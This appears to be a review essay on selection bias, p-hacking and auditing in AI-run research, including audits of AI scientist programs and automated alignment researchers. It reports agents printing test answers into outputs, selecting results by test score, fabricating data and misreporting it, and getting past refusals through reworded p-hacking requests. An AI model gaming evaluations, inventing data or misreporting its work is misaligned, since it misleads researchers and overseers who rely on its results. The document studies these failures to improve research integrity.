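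Passing the test is also weak evidence that a feature is specific to a language. FeatureFinder returned 8,353 candidates for five language families, and a language model that checked whether they were specific and relevant kept 69. If the p-values are valid, chance should account for only about eight false candidates at the threshold of 0.001, so most of the rejected features were either products of the clustering or real differences that weren't specific to the language. For example, a feature for accented letters could separate French from English without being specific to French.

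A test on a different kind of network is more convincing, because luck in the search would be very unlikely to produce its result. Other researchers had spent about a day tracing by hand how a small model closes quotation marks in Python code, and identified four important neurons. FeatureFinder ranked one of them first among the 4,096 neurons in that layer for double quotes, and another near the top for single quotes.

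InterpAgent has no such correction in FeatureExplainer, the part that writes explanations. FeatureExplainer starts from a one-shot explanation, revises it up to four times, and ranks all the versions on seven measures. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised version came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini, and conclude that revision consistently helps.

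If the original and its four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The revisions by Claude and Gemini won at almost exactly that rate, and those by GPT-4o mini won less often. The 80% baseline is a little too high, because similar versions tend to score well or badly together. If the four revisions were practically identical, one of them would come first only half the time by chance. Revision may help, but these win rates are weak evidence for it. A better test would compare only the original and the final version, on prompts that the agent hadn't used to choose the final version.

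### An agent that printed the answers

Agents can also exploit a score deliberately or semi-deliberately, as happened in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The paper had coding agents design interpretable prediction models, which were small programs that predict a number from a table of data and print a description of how they do it. It measured interpretability by having GPT-4o read only the description and answer questions such as what the program would predict for a given input.

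The agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrote the programs to improve both this score and the accuracy of the predictions. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues had written 200 interpretability tests and split them at random, giving the agents 43 and keeping 157 for checking.

Some models did well on the 43 development tests but much worse on the 157 held-out tests. The researchers often found the answers to the development tests printed in these models' descriptions. This was most common with Codex at its highest effort setting, although the agents were instructed not to write in the answers without building a real model. Without the held-out tests, these models would have looked like some of the most interpretable.

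The two sets of scores broadly agreed for most of the other models. After removing the suspicious ones, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because they had removed the models for which the scores disagreed most. However, their main comparison with existing methods uses the held-out tests, where the best new models still combined accuracy and interpretability better than the existing methods did.

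They then chose ten of the top performers and gave them to four AI data-analysis agents as tools. The held-out scores of those ten are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same scores to choose them. But the tools also improved the agents' work on a separate benchmark of 13 datasets, by 8% for the strongest agent and 73% for the weakest. GPT-4o graded that work too, by comparing it with analyses by human experts. Promoting other software packages in the same way made little difference, so the gain probably came from the models themselves.

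Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the test questions from the agent and letting it submit models through an interface. This would stop the agent from copying the answers. But if it still received a score after every change, it could overfit to the 43 tests by trial and error, although more slowly.

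## AI scientist systems that choose results by test score

Some AI programs carry out a whole study and write the paper, so they also decide which of their experiments to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to propose a method, write and run the code, and draft the paper. The most serious problem the audit found was post-hoc selection bias, which is evaluating several methods on the test data and reporting only the one that did best. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the programs preferred easy benchmarks, used test data in training, or reported only flattering metrics.

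### An invented task

Language models have probably seen most public benchmarks during training, so a good score on one could come from memory, and a preference for one could simply reflect its popularity. Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Other conditions concern the order of the shapes, or whether a shape or colour appears an even number of times.

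The programs receive labelled rows and must build a classifier that predicts the labels of new rows. The researchers generated the data themselves, so no model could have memorised the labels. They could also make the labelling rule harder or mislabel some rows on purpose, so they knew the best score an honest method could get.

### Reversing the test scores

Both programs run several experiments and have an automatic judge that decides which is the most promising. Agent Laboratory's judge gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1, and the highest wins. The AI Scientist v2 compares all the experiments at once and picks one. In both programs the judge can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues tested whether those scores influence its choice:

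1. They collected 20 research projects from each program, with a log of every experiment.
2. From each project they took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.
3. They made a second version of each set in which they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and vice versa. The training and validation scores stayed the same.
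4. The program's own judge chose from each version ten times, which makes 200 trials per condition.

A judge that relied on validation scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions. Neither judge did:

| Candidate's validation rank | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
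| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test score, and in none when it had the worst test score. For Agent Laboratory, the figures were 10% and 1%. The effect may be larger in The AI Scientist v2 because it compares the candidates side by side, which could make the highest test score stand out more, but the two programs also differ in other ways.

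The 200 trials come from only 20 projects, so the published p-values, which treat the trials as independent, exaggerate the evidence. This hardly matters for The AI Scientist v2, because even if all ten repeats of each project agreed, the count would go from none of the 20 projects to about ten, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Under the same pessimistic assumption, Agent Laboratory's smaller shift would be borderline significant.

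Preferring the candidate with the best test score can be reasonable, since a careful researcher would suspect a problem with a method that does well in validation but badly on the test. The mistake is to choose a candidate by its test score and then report that same score as an unbiased measurement.

The winner's curse is small here because the test set is large. On the 10,000 test rows in this experiment, the best of five equally good methods scores on average about half a percentage point above its true accuracy, compared with about 3 points on a benchmark of 400 questions. The audit therefore shows that the programs select on test scores, but not that the scores in their papers are badly wrong.

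*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct measurement from prediction contests on the website Kaggle. Choosing an earlier research agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of entries that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck and part is real, because a test score is also evidence of which entry is better.

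The obvious fix is to choose results without using test scores. AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, divides the labelled data into three parts before the search begins. The agents train on 80%. A separate program scores their work on another 10% and returns only the score. It uses the last 10% once, to choose the final entry. Neither the search nor the final choice uses the contest's own test set.

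The hidden scores also made the agents better at the task. When agents calculated their own scores on splits they chose, they reached the 57th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and were still there after 72. With the hidden scores, they reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72. It made little difference whether the final choice used the data that had guided the search or the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents got worse over time because their scores were noisy, for example from lucky splits, rather than because the agents had memorised the data. A fixed, hidden set of reasonable size removed most of the problem, even though the agents' work was scored on it repeatedly.

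### Benchmarks, data and metrics

In the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets ranging from easy to very hard, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Each program had to choose four. They ran each program 1,000 times with a reference score beside each dataset and 1,000 times without. Easier datasets had higher reference scores.

Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 80% when there were no reference scores. Because the list was shuffled, this amounted to choosing at random and did no harm. Taking the first four could do harm on a real list, where the popular or convenient benchmarks usually come first.

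The AI Scientist v2 named its benchmarks in only about a third of its plans. It chose evenly across the difficulty levels when it had no reference scores, but the share from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47% when it had them. The instructions included a request to explain how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which may have encouraged this shift. But they also included a request to beat the reference scores, which were highest on the easy datasets, so a program that was calculating where it could beat them might well have chosen the hard datasets instead.

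Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random to detect peeking at the test data. The other values in a row don't show whether its label was flipped, so even a method that has found the exact rule can score only 80% or 70%. A program that scored well above that would probably have seen the test labels.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71%. Its code used only part of the data. On a random sample of 500 rows, a perfect method would score at least 71% about a third of the time. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them. The researchers found no peeking in these runs either. The program had taken a subsample or generated its own dataset, and a generated dataset would have no deliberate label errors.

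The programs' papers did not always disclose that a dataset was invented. A reader who sees 100% accuracy on an invented dataset presented as the real one is misled about as badly as if the program had copied the answers. The audit's test for peeking also couldn't have detected post-hoc selection, because choosing the best of five methods adds only half a percentage point, which would not push a score far past the limit. The audit could therefore clear both programs of peeking and still find that they select on test scores.

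To test whether a program chooses flattering metrics, Luo and colleagues used two new measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They mislabelled 30% of the rows with the most shapes so that the shape-weighted score would be lower than the colour-weighted one, and did the reverse with colours. A program that chooses metrics to make its results look good would report only the higher score.

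The order of the instructions mattered more. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both scores when the colour-weighted one came first. Across both programs, 25 of the 80 runs reported exactly one of the two measures, always the shape-weighted score. It was the lower score in 12 of those runs and the higher in 13. Programs that ignored which score was higher would produce about the same split, so there is little sign of deliberate cherry-picking. But The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as the training loss, and the published results don't show whether those made its results look better.

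### Tests of newer agents

Both audited programs date from 2025 and ran on older models; The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini. Shah presented the audit at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that both programs had made up data and engaged in p-hacking, but these results had already been published. Evidence about newer models comes from other researchers.

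*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In 21 runs that tempted the models to peek at a test set and 21 that tempted them to cherry-pick metrics, none did either, though with so few runs the true rate of each could be as high as 13%. But when the data were missing, all seven made some up. Given a file that contained only column headings, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often and disclosed it more.

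This matches the audit's findings on peeking and invented data. It doesn't settle whether newer programs still choose results by test score, because Yang and colleagues used a simple agent with no judge to choose among its experiments.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested agents on work closer to ordinary research. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine recent agents each wrote a paper for all 15. An automated judge found that the agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 papers, or 17%. Altogether, 114 papers broke at least one integrity rule, most often because they didn't match their code. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, compared with six for the next best agent. However, the judge was also GPT-6 Astra and may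 have been lenient with its own work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI-written papers whose human reviewers read all the code and every call to the language model. Seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate how common this behaviour is.

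The results are worse when the data contain nothing to find. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents should have reported a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The request encouraged the agents to search for a result, but agents also report too many false positives under neutral instructions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to predict investment returns and reported finding them in 16 to 44% of samples where returns were unpredictable. A conventional test, corrected for multiple comparisons, found predictability in 8% of them.

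Gunsilius and colleagues also found a way to measure selection in a single finished analysis. Like Luo and colleagues, they change the results and see whether the choice changes. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it picks the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

$$p\times\frac{\text{how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks at least as good}}{\text{how often the agent picks the analysis overall}}$$

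Suppose the agent picks an analysis in 20% of all reruns, but in 60% of those where the result looks as good as the original. By Bayes' rule, a result that good is three times as likely when the agent chose to report the analysis as when the analysis is fixed in advance, so a p-value of 0.03 is corrected to 0.09. On a real dataset about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis when the result was significant, even though it had tried to limit its search. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the same analysis every time, so its p-value would need no correction.

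Researchers can apply this correction without counting what the agent tried, but they must be able to run the same agent many more times. The correction also assumes that no human changed the instructions after seeing early results.

### What a reader can tell from the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect these problems. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit the projects using either the paper alone or the paper with the program's logs and code.

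| | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four problems | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts, post-hoc selection only | 54% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. This is unsurprising for post-hoc selection, because a paper about the best of 20 methods can read exactly like a paper about the only method tried, whereas the logs list the other 19.

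A 30% false-positive rate is too high for an auditor to work unsupervised. If 10 papers in 100 have a given problem, the auditor would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. It could still help decide which papers a person should check first.

The accuracy figures are also rough. The programs had rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers inserted those problems into existing projects by hand, and inserted problems may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The printed instructions for detecting post-hoc selection end by asking about data leakage, apparently a copying mistake. If the auditor received the same instructions, its 70% accuracy figure may be too low. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it still couldn't recover information missing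 from a paper.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. The case is at least as strong in safety research, where the reader may be a developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard. Suppose an agent tries 30 versions of a monitor meant to catch a model lying, scores them all on the same 400 conversations, and writes up the one that caught 90% of the lies. Some of that 90% is luck, and a developer who reads only the write-up can't tell how much. The same problem arises with smaller choices that a paper might not mention, such as the random seeds that some of Anthropic's Claude agents selected in a later experiment.

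An agent can p-hack without meaning to mislead. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, counts it as p-hacking when an agent tries many tests, metrics or seeds and presents the one that passes, regardless of how the agent represents this to itself. The survey also says that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded, so an auditor who asks for logs may find them incomplete. Reading the logs is also not enough to check them, which is why tools such as MechEvalAgent run the code again.

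Some newer projects keep much better records. Samuel Schmidgall, the first author of Agent Laboratory, later co-led an experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents kept a ledger showing which output file each of 1.92 million published figures came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A ledger like this would expose an invented dataset or a number with no experiment behind it, but not post-hoc selection, because the best of 30 results also has a genuine output file. To expose selection, the ledger would also have to include the 29 unreported results.

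## Language models analysing the same data in many ways

A complete log would show every result an agent left out, but an agent can also bias a finding without omitting any results. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies how a higher minimum wage affected employment. Suppose it looks at the data, sees a larger change among teenagers than among adults, and tests only the teenagers. If the increase had no effect, and the two groups are independent and equally well measured, this single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 9.75% of the time. The rate would be the same if the agent had tested both groups and reported only the more significant result.

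An analyst who chooses an analysis after seeing the data gets a misleading p-value, even if they run only one test and don't intend to p-hack. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. Each decision in an analysis, such as whom to include or what to adjust for, is a fork. AI agents can't reliably fix the problem by correcting for the number of tests. Agents in simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues tried, but they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

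Forking paths also lead honest analysts to different answers. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players of colour. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds (0.89 times) to almost triple the odds (2.93 times). In a 2022 study of immigration and support for the welfare state, the organisers coded each team's decisions, but 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

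### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave the immigration question to AI agents, whose every step they could log. They added three other questions on which researchers disagree:

- whether coffee affects health, using a US health survey
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, using a survey of about 51,000 high school students
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, using data on 5,912 people

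The agents were copies of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief, such as that immigration erodes support for welfare, and 20 received the opposite belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told which result to reach. Each agent fitted 100 models in batches of ten, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one model to report. Each of the 160 reports took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

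The two sides reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, they estimated how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one percentage point, and their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points. Among 42 human teams with known views on immigration, the difference was 0.028, so the difference between the agents was 72% as large.

This figure compares the averages of the two sides, and the agents match the human teams much less closely on a different measure. The gap in Z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors, was 5.7 among the agents and 0.6 among the human teams. Since the agents' estimates were no further apart than the teams', at least some agents must have reported much smaller standard errors. One possible reason is that they treated the survey's 152,000 respondents as independent, although immigration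 was measured for only about 107 combinations of country and year, which would make their estimates look far more precise than they were.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any link with attitudes was due to chance. The gap between the two sides shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear. Analytical choices can therefore produce disagreement from noise alone, although most of the gap depended on patterns in the real data.

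In the logs, the two sides' first ten models gave nearly identical results on every question, and the results diverged as the agents chose what to try next. For example, two agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Adjusting may well have been right, but the agent's belief influenced whether it looked for a reason to adjust. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final models whose results favoured their beliefs more than their average results did.

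The requirement that every agent fit 100 models matters because an agent that fits one sensible model and stops has little to select from. The first round suggests that such an agent's stated belief would hardly affect the result.

A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 31 cases a majority found no such error. Miao and colleagues conclude that the sides disagreed because of selective exploration rather than flawed work. The reviews support this less than they seem to, because the reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis. The AI also agreed with the majority of experts in 28 of the 40 cases. If it passed 86% of this sample, as it did overall, about that much agreement would be expected by chance. Still, the AI passed reports from both sides at similar rates, so errors on one side alone probably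 don't explain the gap.

### Asking an agent to p-hack

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave the two coding agents data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They varied how they described the research and how strongly they pressed the agents for a significant result. Balani and Panda (2026) explain in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions. When the researchers asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

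The agents stopped refusing when the request was reworded to ask them to explore the uncertainty by trying other specifications. They then searched through specifications systematically and produced inflated estimates. The amount of inflation depended on how many choices the research design left open, which makes sense because a randomised experiment with one outcome leaves an agent few choices to exploit, while a study that must adjust for differences between groups leaves many.

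Refusals are a poor safeguard. Trying many specifications to see how much the answer changes is good practice, so an agent should not refuse to do it. The misconduct is reporting the largest estimate as the finding, which a user can do after the agent has finished.

The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested were much less restrained, probably because they could choose what to test and were told to find something compelling. Asher and colleagues' agents started from published studies, which gave them less freedom.

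The wording of a request can also change a model's conclusion after the analysis is finished. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the request. When the summary showed a real effect, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it if the request was to be brutally critical, and none did if the request was neutral. The model was partly following instructions, because it had been told to look only for weaknesses. But when a confounding variable caused the result, the model misread it in none of 60 responses, whether it was told to be critical or to find something positive. A clear warning in the data seems to limit the influence of wording.

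### Publishing every analysis

The same cheap labour that helps a researcher find a favourable analysis can also show readers all the others. A multiverse analysis does this in four steps:

1. List the decisions in the analysis and, for each one, the options that an informed analyst could defend.
2. Run every combination that makes sense. Three outcomes, four sets of control variables, two samples and two statistical models make 48 analyses.
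3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them with the choices behind each one. This plot is a specification curve.
4. Shuffle the data to break the relationship under study, rerun all 48 analyses, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone gives an equally strong set of results.

The last step is necessary because the 48 analyses use much of the same data. If chance makes one positive, it will probably make many others positive too, so 40 positive results out of 48 may be weak evidence.

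Miao and colleagues built a specification curve for the immigration question from their agents' logs. They added 20 agents with no stated belief and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed the AI review. The estimates were negative in 71% of them, and the choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country were much more likely to produce negative estimates, while those that used the number of new arrivals were more likely to produce positive ones. The pro-immigration agents favoured the new-arrivals measure. Knowing this, readers can consider which measure suits the question, which is more useful than debating the individual estimates.

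A program given only the choices behind two analyses, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, could identify the positive one 92% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the cross-validation split the data by analysis rather than by agent, so near-copies from the same agent could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, the choices recorded in the logs explain much more of the results than the human teams' coded decisions did.

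Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. For a result *t*, it is

$$m=2\times\min(\text{share of analyses at or below }t,\ \text{share at or above }t)$$

If only 2% of the analyses give a result as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04. An m-value compares the reported result with those from other possible analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with those the same analysis would give on hypothetical new data. Running the agents for this comparison cost about $100.

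Of 897 results that the human teams reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the teams may also have used sound methods that the agents neglected, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent tried.

A small m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that path, but it does not show that the path was wrong. The fact that 71% of the estimates were negative also doesn't show that the true effect is negative, because the share would have been lower if the agents had happened to prefer data on new arrivals. A multiverse can hide a real effect if someone fills it with poor analyses. Balaji and colleagues cite a criticism that most multiverses include alternatives without justification and can turn into analytic "black holes".

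A list of decisions prepared in advance can also be too short. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) let agents work more freely. About a third of the 1,120 decisions the researchers recovered didn't fit their prepared list, and at least one of those changed a conclusion. Balaji and colleagues' tool, ForkSCOPE, therefore builds the list after the analyses are done, using the agents' code and reports. It also flags decisions that appear in the code but not in the reports.

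Researchers can use language models to run alternative analyses of published studies themselves. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an automated check on the data and code of 4,452 economics articles. The check included a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether results change under other reasonable choices. The workflow flagged discrepancies between the recalculated and published findings in 78% of the articles or their appendices, though a flagged discrepancy can be minor.

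The older remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data. It works badly when they use a language model to measure results, as in a safety study where a model judges whether answers are harmful. The researchers can try several prompts on the judge, see which one gives a significant result, and then register that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can try it out beforehand.

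An agent that can run 300 versions of an experiment on a language model can often easily plot and publish all 300 results, but readers still have to interpret them. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, puts the difficulty this way: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" The question is easiest to answer when one identifiable choice changes the result. For example, if the result holds with four wordings and vanishes with the fifth, the next experiment should be about wording.

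### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

A multiverse built by agents includes only the analysis choices they think of. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams that had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. Some hypotheses were simple, such as whether clients' share of trading volume had changed over time. Others, such as whether the market had become more efficient, first required the analyst to choose a measure.

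The model's estimates varied much less than the human teams' estimates, and on the more complex hypotheses their median also differed. Huang and colleagues traced the differences to particular analytical choices. To measure change over time, the model mostly fitted a straight-line trend, while human teams were more evenly divided between that and two ways of averaging the change from one period to the next. The model almost never used daily data, though many teams did, and it rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of trading. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

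These differences are not necessarily mistakes, because Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from what the human teams did, and they accept that some human choices were questionable. Their set-up may also have made the model's analyses look more uniform than they would normally be. The data were confidential, so the model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers. The model received feedback on whether the code had failed or left values missing, but it never saw the trades, and an analyst who can't see outliers has less reason to remove them. One advantage of this restriction is that the model couldn't choose its methods by looking at the results.

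Copies of a model do not always agree. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a US stock fund, and the agents differed substantially, particularly in what they chose to measure. Such disagreement is useful because it reveals analytical choices that affect the result. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the copies may share a bias that leads them all to the same wrong answer.

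Suppose the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The average of *k* runs is then only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, 100 runs are worth about two. The runs themselves can't reveal ρ, because an error that they all share doesn't show up as a difference between them. Estimating it requires an outside standard, such as the human teams' results or a simulated dataset with a known answer.

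Repeating the analysis with a different model is a partial check. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4, in 93% of cases it agreed with the original on whether a human result was in the extreme 5%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on quirks of Claude. But both models explored the same seven kinds of choice in the same survey, so neither could have revealed a problem with how the survey measured support for welfare.

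## Nine Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of agents working on an alignment problem in which every attempt gets a score. By contrast, nobody can score agents that study the effect of immigration on support for welfare, because nobody knows the true effect. On the alignment problem, two human researchers had reached 0.23 on a scale where 1 is ideal. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, but they could check their score as often as they liked.

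### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of their answers, which will become harder if models come to know more than the people judging them. Researchers can study this problem now through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model takes the human's place. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. At worst, the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes, and at best it works out the task and does as well as if the labels had been correct.

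Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and has to pick the better one. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student with a PGR of 0.97 would get 79.4% right. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

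In this example, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. If the teacher and the ceiling were only 5 points apart, each percentage point would add 0.2, so a little luck on the test could change the PGR a lot.

### How the agents reached 0.97

Anthropic calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each had its own workspace and the code for the human researchers' methods. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. Each got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

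The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The two researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The comparison favors the agents, because they had the equivalent of about 33 days of work around the clock and could invent new methods. But $22 an hour is cheap for research, and most of the agents' ideas were simple enough for Wen and colleagues to understand quickly.

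One method, which scored 0.78, is meant to correct the teacher's labels. It prompts the untrained strong model, using several wordings, to choose between replies. It then estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's choices to make new labels, and trains the student on them. Another method, which scored 0.93, trains the student with 16 different random seeds and averages the answers, among other steps.

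### Why 0.97 is not a clean test result

The agents never received the correct test labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. But they could submit any number of predictions and use each score to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

Some agents used the scores to select random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same kind of model with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. If the scores of models that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 20 will score about 1.9 points above the average. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, that adds 0.09 to the PGR in one round.

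Part of such a gain comes from luck on the test questions and would disappear on new ones. The rest may be real, because some seeds produce better models. Even then, the advantage belongs to one trained model, not the method, so anyone who reruns the method with new seeds should expect the average result. Averaging the results from 16 seeds avoids this problem because it doesn't single out the lucky ones.

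A similar problem arises when an agent writes several programs for the same idea and keeps the best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared selected programs with new ones written from the same description, on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs were ahead by only about 0.4 percentage points, and the size of this advantage is uncertain. In one analysis, limited to programs that followed the description faithfully, removing a single task cut the advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01.

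The obvious remedy for seed selection is to rerun the best result with new seeds. The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) measure how much scores vary between seeds. They accept a large improvement immediately, but accept a small one only if a run with a second seed also beats the current best. This is still fairly lenient, because if the current best's score reflects its true quality, a change that makes no difference has a 50% chance of beating it on each run, and so at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its best result with several new seeds and reports their average. That removes the luck of the seed, but not luck on the test questions if the reruns use the same ones.

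Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the weak-to-strong problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected.

Picking the highest of many scores is unlikely to explain most of the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 by itself. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions, the gap was 20 points, and the agents had tried 1,000 equally good methods. The luckiest method would score about 4 points too high, which would add 0.21 to the PGR. The actual rise of 0.74 would be almost 15 points. But agents that learn from each score can in theory exploit a test much more than this, so results on other data are better evidence.

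### What survived on new data

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They could tune the methods' settings but not add or remove steps. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

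The score of 0.94 on maths is the strongest evidence that the best method does something useful, because luck on the chat questions can't produce it. The score may be somewhat too high if the researchers used it to tune the settings. Two methods are too few to show how often the agents' ideas would transfer.

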